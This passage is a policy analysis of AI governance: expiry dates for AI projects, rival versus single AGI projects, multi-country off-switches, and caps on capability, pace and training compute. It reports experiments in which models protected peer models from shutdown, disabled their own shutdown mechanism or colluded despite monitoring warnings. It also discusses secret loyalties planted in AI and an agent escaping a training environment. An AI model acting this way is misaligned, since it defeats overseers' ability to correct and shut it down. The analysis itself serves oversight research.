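Overseers gain nothing from a deadline if everyone knows they will renew. Officials say that Section 702 supplies material for over 60% of the intelligence briefing the president gets each day (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Officials warned in November that delay would put lives at risk. Congress did let the law lapse, but it knew collection would continue for months, so the deadline won't really be tested until March 2027.

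Even a minor agency can seem too useful to let expire. In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, and the governor kept it running with disaster powers still in force from a hurricane two years earlier. An AI project that ran hospitals or power grids would be far harder to let expire, and its leaders would have a reason to make as many people as possible depend on it before the next renewal vote.

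The two surveillance laws suggest a partial answer. When Section 215 lapsed, investigators went back to the narrower powers they had held before 2001. If Section 702's last orders expire, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, and getting one would be impossible for most of the 350,000 targets. Congress could accept the loss of Section 215 much more easily, so its threat to let that power lapse was more believable. Overseers of an AI project could set an expiry date for its right to train new models but let the existing ones keep running. If that right expired, the project would lose something it wanted, but hospitals would keep their AI.

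### Deciding on renewal without understanding the body

A renewal vote is a form of review, and the Section 215 extensions show that it can mean little when the voters lack the facts. Better facts don't always settle the matter. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics could not agree on how to interpret the numbers after the 56 changes of 2024. Rost points out that delegation normally works because whoever grants a power can monitor its use, assess the results and take it back. A sunset clause makes the power easier to take back but doesn't make its use easier to monitor or its results easier to assess. Rost also expects a far more capable AI to understand its overseers better than they understand it, which would help it win a renewal vote.

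The default still helps outmatched overseers, because a body that can't show them why it should continue doesn't automatically continue. They can also make renewal depend on things they can check, such as whether the project has stayed within its limit on computing power. But if they renew whenever the project's AI produces a convincing report, the expiry date adds little to ordinary review.

Overseers could avoid the judgement by setting a term that nobody can renew. The Roman dictatorship came close. The dictator's six months ran out whether he had done well or badly, and for about three centuries dictators generally left by the deadline, often early. The Romans then went 120 years without appointing one. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, just after his army took Rome, and the assembly gave him the post with no time limit. Julius Caesar later received a ten-year term and then, in 44 BC,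 one for life.

Each man was powerful enough to get a law that set the six-month rule aside, so neither had to defy it. An AI project could seek a similar exemption from a treaty and use its own systems to argue for it. The project's founders could guard against this by making an extension harder to approve than the original mandate, and by issuing chip licences that expire on the same day as the mandate.

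## One AGI project or several rivals

An expiry date or a chip licence can stop an AI project, but the people who control that limit still know less about the project's work than those doing it. If three separate organisations had AI of similar ability, two of them could read the third's safety case and might find a flaw that human inspectors would miss. They would also have a reason to look, because exposing a competitor can bring in customers or government contracts. The only fixed limit in this arrangement is the rule that the organisations must stay separate. It still relies on review, but the reviewers would no longer be outmatched.

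Having several rival projects also makes the capture of any one less decisive. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of being captured by a faction that wants to abuse it. With one project, there is a 10% chance that such a faction controls all the most advanced AI. With three projects and independent risks, the chance that at least one is captured rises to 27%, but the chance that all three are captured is only 0.1%. This is an improvement if the other projects can contain a captured one.

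### The case for a single project

Rival projects have a reason to skimp on safety and little freedom to pause. A single project could pause when its AI became good enough to build its own successors, and Forethought thinks the ability to do so for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A single project would also have fewer security systems for thieves to break into.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that these advantages may be smaller than they look. Regulation could slow all the competitors at once, and companies sometimes compete to look safer, for example by scrutinising each other's systems. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead over China and leave more time to pause, but China might respond by pooling its own. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to slow it down. A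 single project would probably get better protection from the government but would attract earlier and more serious attacks.

A simpler argument for one project is that each additional developer adds another chance of disaster. If every project had a 5% chance of releasing an AI that caused a catastrophe, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one of five independent projects would do so. Rivals that think differently are more likely to catch one another's mistakes, but they also make a wider range of mistakes, and a single mistake may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

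### Forethought's two answers

In 2024, Forethought guessed that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less pressure to sell its best AI to anyone else and closer ties to the US government. Rules could limit the project, but its leaders could abandon them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. In January 2026, Forethought tentatively supported an international project with a monopoly on AGI.

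Someone can hold both views, because the two projects would differ in who could restrain them. The 2024 paper was mostly about a project inside the United States, and it raised the question of what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Other governments might be able to stop the international project from doing this, since they would hold half the chips and parts of the key to the models. The 2024 paper also says that a convincing way to limit a single project could change its conclusion.

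The appeal of the international monopoly therefore depends on those controls, and nobody has yet built chips that need several governments' signatures to run. Until somebody does, the 2024 objection mostly still holds. Concentration of power was also one of Forethought's main hesitations in 2026, when it compared the international project with well-regulated private companies.

Some arrangements fall between a single project and several rivals. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models slightly less capable than the best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several projects could continue separately but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

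### Three routes to a coup

Anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Having several rival AI projects would protect against some of these more than others.

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them. Rivals are little help if every company supplies the same government on the same terms.
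- Developers could give an AI a secret loyalty that passes security tests and shows itself only after the military has come to depend on the system. Experts at a rival company might find it.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Rivals help most here, because others would have similar AI.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three suppliers each ran a third of an army's drones, a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI would give a plotter control of only a third of them. But three American companies all answer to the same president, so rivals in one country protect much less against a coup by its government than against a coup by a company.

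### Bostrom's companies and a shared off-switch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. He expects established property rights and company law to be more reliable than a new institution created for the purpose. The host government could still regulate the companies or halt their work, but it would promise not to nationalise them, and influential shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Foreign governments could vote as shareholders, perhaps with a ceiling of 20% for any one country. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several.

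The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would instead gather most of the chips for advanced AI in a few monitored sites under a new international organisation. It builds on the idea that rival states can already deter one another from trying to dominate through AI, because each could sabotage the others' data centres. A large enough minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could together switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, a state with the means could attack the sites, which would be far from cities.

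| | Bostrom's model | Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds advanced AI | One or more companies | Developers under one international organisation |
| Where the chips are | Ideally in several countries | In a few monitored sites |
| What restrains the builders | Shareholders, courts, regulators and perhaps a shared off-switch | Monitoring, off-switches and the threat of attack |
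| Main danger | The host government breaks its promises | The organisation or a host country seizes the sites |

Bostrom also describes a shared off-switch. Several countries would each hold a key, and the data centres would keep running only while enough countries sent regular signed messages. In one example, any two-thirds of the countries could force a halt. Suppose nine countries hold keys and each has a 50% chance of recognising a real danger. Under a 30% threshold, three countries must act, and they halt the work about 91% of the time. Under a two-thirds threshold, six must act, and they halt it only about 25% of the time. The lower threshold also causes more false halts. If each country had a 10% chance of a false alarm, three or more would wrongly force a halt about 5% of the time, whereas six almost never would. These figures assume that the countries decide independently.

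The 1946 atomic plan would have spread the plants among countries so that seizing a few gained nobody much. Concentrating the chips does the opposite, because a host that took over one of the few sites and defeated its switches would have a large part of the world's best hardware. The threat of attack is also dangerous. Under the proposal, European states would warn others early that they might respond to a bid for dominance with escalating measures, but the proposal's author is unsure whether this pressure would do more good than harm.

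Both designs still depend on review. Bostrom expects AGI to develop too fast for ordinary regulation, so much would depend on the judgement of executives and officials. The multi-sovereign organisation would monitor everything its AI systems did in the outside world. Competing companies would have experts who could judge one another's AI, but company law gives one company no power to halt another. The states in the multi-sovereign plan could halt the work, but they would rely largely on the organisation's own AI to know when to do so. It might be better to combine several independent developers who examine each other's systems with several governments that can halt the work.

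### How independent would the rivals be?

Suppose a project abuses its power while three rivals watch it, and each rival has a 50% chance of missing the abuse. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If the same flaw causes all their misses, the chance is 50%, the same as with only one rival watching.

Experiments suggest that different companies' AI models share many flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Rival AGI projects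 would all use very accurate models, so their models would probably make similar errors too.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of statements, deciding for example whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one.

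Kohli's measure comes from survey statistics. If a panel has k judges and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6.

The third column of the next table assumes that the rivals all reach the same verdict in 39% of cases and judge independently in the rest, which gives the correlation Kohli found.

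| Number of rivals | All miss the abuse if independent | All miss it at Kohli's correlation | All miss it if they share one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 20% | 50% |

Three rivals are still much better than one in the third column, but going from three to nine achieves little.

These experiments used short questions with fixed answers, and many of the models are now old. Real rival projects would have human staff, informants and different evidence, which should make them more independent than a panel of models reading the same text. They would lose much of that independence if they hired from the same small group of researchers and let AI do most of the checking.

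How overseers combine the rivals' verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Overseers who waited for most rivals to agree would therefore discard many correct verdicts that only a minority reached. They could instead pause a project whenever any rival raised an alarm, without first deciding who was right.

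Such a rule would cause more unnecessary pauses. If three rivals each raised a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one would do so about 14% of the time. A rival might also raise an alarm just to delay a competitor. Overseers could discourage this by making the accuser pause too.

### AI systems that protect each other

Rival bodies would rely on their own AI to examine one another's systems, and that AI might not report honestly. *Peer preservation* is an AI model's tendency to protect another model from being shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests of eight leading models on simulated office tasks. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that a team from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses set the tasks in a fictional AI company. One model had to evaluate another or manage its files, and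 doing this faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown.

All eight models protected other models in some trials, at rates of up to 99%, though nobody had told them to. They did so more for models that had cooperated with them before, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Some models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with another model present and in 1% of trials alone. The researchers do not know why the models behaved this way.

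*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes a repeat of the experiment with five of the models. Most results went in the same direction, but some rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it retested one model, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In four models, the replication found no significant difference between protecting an AI and protecting a human employee who might be fired. This looks more like general leniency than loyalty among AI systems. Leniency would still be a problem if an honest report meant shutting down a rival's model, though AI systems from competing companies might have less history of cooperation and so less reason to be lenient.

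AI agents can also cooperate against their instructions without an experimenter setting it up, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Those agents all belonged to one company, so the incident is weaker evidence that agents from rival projects would cooperate.

Warning AI agents that they are being monitored may do little to prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes tests of agents making market decisions, in which such warnings generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, agents colluded more after a warning that their reasoning would be monitored, but their written reasoning looked no more suspicious to the two small models that judged it. A more capable reader might have noticed something.

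Even an honest investigator could struggle to prove collusion. Human cartels may leave minutes or written agreements, but *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that AI systems may coordinate without an explicit agreement. If two rivals' systems approve the same unsafe plan, they may be colluding or may share a blind spot. Punishing the rivals might deter collusion, but it would not help either system see the flaw.

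### Agreements between the leaders

The leaders of rival projects could collude too. If each had something to hide, they might all keep quiet, or they might agree to share power instead of competing for it.

In the standard economic model of price-fixing, equal firms share a monopoly's profit, and a firm that cheats takes the whole profit once before the arrangement collapses. With two firms, cheating doesn't pay if each values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. With nine firms, the threshold rises to 89%, because each firm gets a smaller share from cooperating. More rivals therefore make a secret pact harder to keep, but they also mean more racing and more places to secure.

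Competition authorities try to break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. An AI treaty could do the same by letting the first project to report a pact keep its licence to train new models. This promise would mean little if the pact had already given its members control of the government offering it.

Shared ownership could weaken rivalry without any secret agreement. Bostrom suggests that investors could protect themselves by buying shares in every likely winner. An investor who owned a large part of all three companies might not want one to expose another and lower the other's value. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, already control about a quarter of the votes in the largest listed US companies. A rule against holding large stakes in more than one AGI company would reduce this problem, and regulators could check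 compliance from share registers.

### Keeping one rival from pulling ahead

Rival AIs can oversee one another only while they are roughly equal. In the earlier chess-rating example, an equal overseer succeeds half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind succeeds about 9% of the time. Two independent rivals level with the leader would therefore both miss a problem 25% of the time, rising to 83% if both fell 400 points behind.

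AI that does AI research could open such a gap quickly, because the project with the best AI would also have the best researchers to build its next model. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the possibility that bottlenecks could slow progress and competitors could soon catch up, but nobody can count on that.

In 2024, Forethought suggested three ways to hold a leader back. The first is ordinary review, with outsiders overseeing how the leader trains and uses its AI. The second would require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The third would require it to sell competitors the weights of any model that took a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold every year, the third rule would keep competitors about a year behind at most. If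 progress sped up, they would get older models sooner.

Effective compute is hard to measure, because an inspector can count chips and hours but has to judge how much the leader's methods have improved. A rule based on raw FLOP would avoid that judgement but be easy to evade, because a company that learned to get ten times as much from the same chips would show no lead. The leader could also keep its best model secret. Each sale of weights would give thieves another copy to steal, which would undo some of the security that regulators want.

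Somebody also has to enforce these rules against a company that may be very useful to its own government. In Bostrom's single-company version, governments might subsidise the chosen company and restrict its competitors' access to chips. A government afraid of falling behind China could be tempted to do the same for whichever company was ahead. A ceiling on the share of advanced chips that any one company may use would be easier to check than a limit on effective compute, though better methods could still give one company a lead. Governments would need to agree on the ceiling while the companies were still level and nobody knew which one it would hold back.

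## Proposals to cap how far AI may exceed people

Even if AI companies are kept equally capable, they could all advance until no parliament or inspectorate could follow what they did. Another answer is to stop the gap between AI and its overseers from growing that wide, by limiting what AI can do, how fast it improves, or how much computing power goes into it.

This idea gained support inside the industry in the autumn of 2026. Newton reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) that several speakers at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofits, wanted to limit how intelligent future systems may become. Eight weeks later, on 30 November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals.

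### OpenAI's ceiling

The limits in Altman and Brockman's essay for OpenAI would apply to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Altman and Brockman would loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

They would keep such limits even if researchers learned to give AI the right aims. They write that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also want the limits to bind every leading company, so that careful ones don't fall behind. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a closed training environment,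 and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

A sensible first threshold is the point where people can no longer monitor the models, but it is hard to tell when a model has reached it. A model that had learned to hide its aims might seem easier to monitor than an honest one with untidy reasoning. Somebody would have to judge whether monitoring still worked, and the company would have most of the evidence.

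The essay leaves open where the first limit should sit and who would check compliance, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair to the essay as written, because each company could decide for itself that its safeguards were adequate. If an outside body could refuse permission, the same two principles would restrain companies considerably. Newton points out that the means to enforce such a rule don't exist yet, that no single company or country could impose it, and that the current US government opposes it.

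### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text, so developers should compare how well their models predict text (Pachocki, 2026).

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has never seen.

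Suppose the test text has only two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and we take the square root, 1/4, because there are two tokens. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Since lower perplexity is better, a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

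OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, measured on some of its own internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this score corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

The measure has an advantage over counting chips because it also reflects improvements in method. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks it is a much better direction than compute for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls it a natural thing to set limits on.

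Comparing companies by perplexity is harder because a developer can lower the score just by changing the model's vocabulary, as the notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* explain. Suppose one model treats "unfair" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another splits it into "un" and "fair" and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the second has a perplexity of 4. Regulators could fix this by averaging over letters instead of tokens.

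A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training that taught them to reason through problems before answering. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so the measure would have reflected more of 2026's progress, but a company close to the limit could shift its effort back to the later stages.

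Nobody knows at which score monitoring would stop working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A limit on the score would therefore be largely a guess, though it would be easy to check. Regulators could do so without understanding the model, provided that they ran the test themselves on text they had kept secret and made sure the company hadn't given them a deliberately weakened version.

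### Limits on pace

Anthropic's Dario Amodei would slow AI down without setting a final ceiling. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would, among other things, require a company that had built a much more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially.

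The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human involvement. Evaluators would have two or three months to study a model before it could be used to develop the next one. It is easy to tell from the date when the wait ends, but inspectors would need access to the company's internal systems to confirm that researchers weren't using the model early.

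The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" also leaves room for evasion. Ten successive 10% improvements would make a system about 2.6 times as capable, but a company might argue that none of them was significant on its own.

Even without evasion, the delay would be modest. Lifland (2026) estimated it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland generously assumed that the waiting period would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement.

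| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The delays are short partly because a company can keep researching with its older models while it waits. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. According to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, it has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lifland's model suggests that this pause, with other research continuing, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

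Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer, and thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Lifland would also cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Companies would find it hard to evade this cap by splitting one big improvement into small ones. But somebody would have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, and companies would have a reason to mislabel their research, just as banks had a reason to understate their risks.

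Congress is considering a broader power in the SAFE AI Act. Three members of the House published an outline of the bill in November, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts the draft among the strongest AI bills so far. A power to impose limits isn't itself a structural limit, because officials would first have to decide that capabilities were growing too fast.

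### Caps on computing power

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes preventing anyone from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, while encouraging powerful tools that lack at least one of those properties. Governments would cap the computing power used to train a system and the computing power used to run it. The second cap matters because even a model of ordinary ability becomes hard to supervise if it works fast enough. If an AI project worked 50 times faster than its board, it would do more than four years of work between monthly meetings.

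*Control Inversion*, a later essay by Aguirre, gives the reason for stopping there, which is that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Aguirre argues that people can't control something they can neither understand nor predict, so the government or company that won the race would end up depending on its AI, although each competitor assumes it will command whatever it builds. Like Rost's argument about accountability, this one assumes a very large capability gap. It is a good reason to avoid such a gap, but it doesn't show how much computing power would create one.

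Aguirre chose to cap computing power because large amounts of it are scarce, expensive and fairly easy to count. In Chapter 8 of the essay, Aguirre suggests enforcing the caps with licensed chips like those in Ansari's survey, or with chips that would limit the size of any cluster by connecting only to others on an approved list.

Two draft treaties would limit AI capabilities by restricting training compute. Forethought's treaty would require the international project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement against premature superintelligence that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, one-thousandth of Forethought's threshold, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

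A developer would need about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, assuming they ran at 40% of their top speed. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.4 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need a million of the same chips for a month and cost about $1.4 billion. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would affect only a few giant companies and governments, whereas one of 10^24 would also stop universities and small firms.

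### How a fixed cap loosens

A fixed cap in FLOP allows more capable AI as developers learn to do more with each operation. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of k every year, then after t years the cap allows results that would originally have needed k^t times the capped amount.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor k of about 2.8 each year. The paper's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, and the difference between those rates compounds quickly.

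| Compute needed halves every | k | Effective loosening after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 6 times | 20 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 23 times | 180 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 150 times | 4,100 times |

On the middle estimate, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would, after three years, allow models that would have needed 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP when the cap was set. Any fixed cap would become almost five times looser in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. The estimate is old, and k may well be higher now that AI does much of the research. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen much faster, but that decline doesn't measure k because it also reflects cheaper chips, competition between sellers and the cost of running a model after training.

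A lower cap still gains time. On the middle estimate, it would take about six and a half years before 10^24 FLOP could achieve what 10^27 FLOP achieves today. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, which would slow k directly. But this ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, since a new method may need only a few people and a small experiment. Amodei's waiting period might slow k with less intrusion, by keeping the best models out of research for part of each year.

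### Many small models and hidden data centres

A developer could also stay under the cap by training several models. Ten specialised models trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP each would all be legal under a limit of 10^27, even though training all ten would take nine times that amount. The models could divide up a task and check one another's work. The Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents, shows how much models can do by coordinating.

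Adding up all the training a company does would close this gap but would also count unrelated projects together. Aguirre's cap on the computing power used to run AI addresses the problem more directly, since ten models working at once use more computing power than one. Lists of approved connections would help less, because models can cooperate by passing short written messages through ordinary computers.

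The threshold also affects how easily a secret project could hide. A million H100 chips would draw about 1.4 gigawatts with their cooling and other equipment, as much as a large power station produces. A thousand would draw about 1.4 megawatts and fit in an unremarkable building. A low cap therefore gives more protection against AI's capabilities but is harder to verify.

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors track AI chips and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The registration rule resembles the 1946 plan's rule on uranium mines, because an unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for. But inspectors would have to account for the millions of chips already sold, and a government that hid a few thousand could carry out a forbidden training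 run within weeks.

### Who may move the limit

Any of these caps will eventually need changing. If a law divided a threshold of 10^27 FLOP by three every year to offset better training methods, the threshold would be about 4 × 10^24 after five years. That is a fifth of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The rule would then apply to a company that used inefficient methods to train a harmless weather model. Exempting narrow systems would help, but officials would have to decide which systems were narrow.

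The proposals handle such changes differently.

| Proposal | What it limits | What can change the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability relative to people | Evidence of better safeguards loosens it |
| Amodei | Use of new models in AI research | An agency can lengthen the wait |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth in capabilities | Officials decide whether to impose a limit |
| Forethought | Training above 10^27 FLOP | The project can approve larger runs |
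| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP | The ban lasts until development can proceed safely |

Letting officials tighten a limit is safer than letting them loosen it. An AI company that deceives an agency still has to wait the 60 to 90 days if the agency can only lengthen the wait, but it can get OpenAI's ceiling raised if the agency has that power. The escape clause in the earlier economic example failed for the same reason, because experts could usually talk weak reviewers into an exception.

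A fixed compute cap weakens every year as better methods get more capability from the same compute. Legislators could write yearly reductions into the law and require a large majority to cancel one. The limit would then hold even if the agency misjudged the latest model, although the reductions would also restrict users of harmless models.

### What a cap would cost

Amodei hopes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. On this view, delay means more deaths. If advanced AI could prevent 20 million deaths a year, a two-month delay would lead to about 3.3 million deaths, the same expected loss as a 0.04% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. A ten-year delay would match a 2.5% chance. Someone who thinks a short pause would reduce the risk of extinction by a percentage point should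 readily accept it, but the case for a cap with no end date requires much more confidence.

Aguirre answers that much of this benefit doesn't require superintelligence, since powerful tools under human control could also speed up medicine. If so, a cap would lead to fewer lost lives than in the example above. How many fewer depends on whether the hardest medical problems need AI beyond the cap, which nobody can tell in advance.

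Opponents also point to rival countries. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the talks failed, he would return to the slowest pace that kept the United States ahead. There is less disagreement about milder limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

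Others distrust the people proposing the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. Newton reports a related fear that exempting AI companies from competition law so they can cooperate on safety might let the leading companies gain even more power.

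Whether a cap protects the leading companies depends on its level. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP that left existing models in use would protect companies that had already trained larger ones, because newcomers could not legally match them. A cap slightly above today's best models would let competitors catch up, because the leaders would have to stop there. Amodei's waiting period should also narrow the lead of the company with the best model, unless the agency gives that company a shorter wait than its competitors. If governments chose the low cap, they could reduce the advantage it creates by requiring owners of existing large models to license them to competitors on equal terms.
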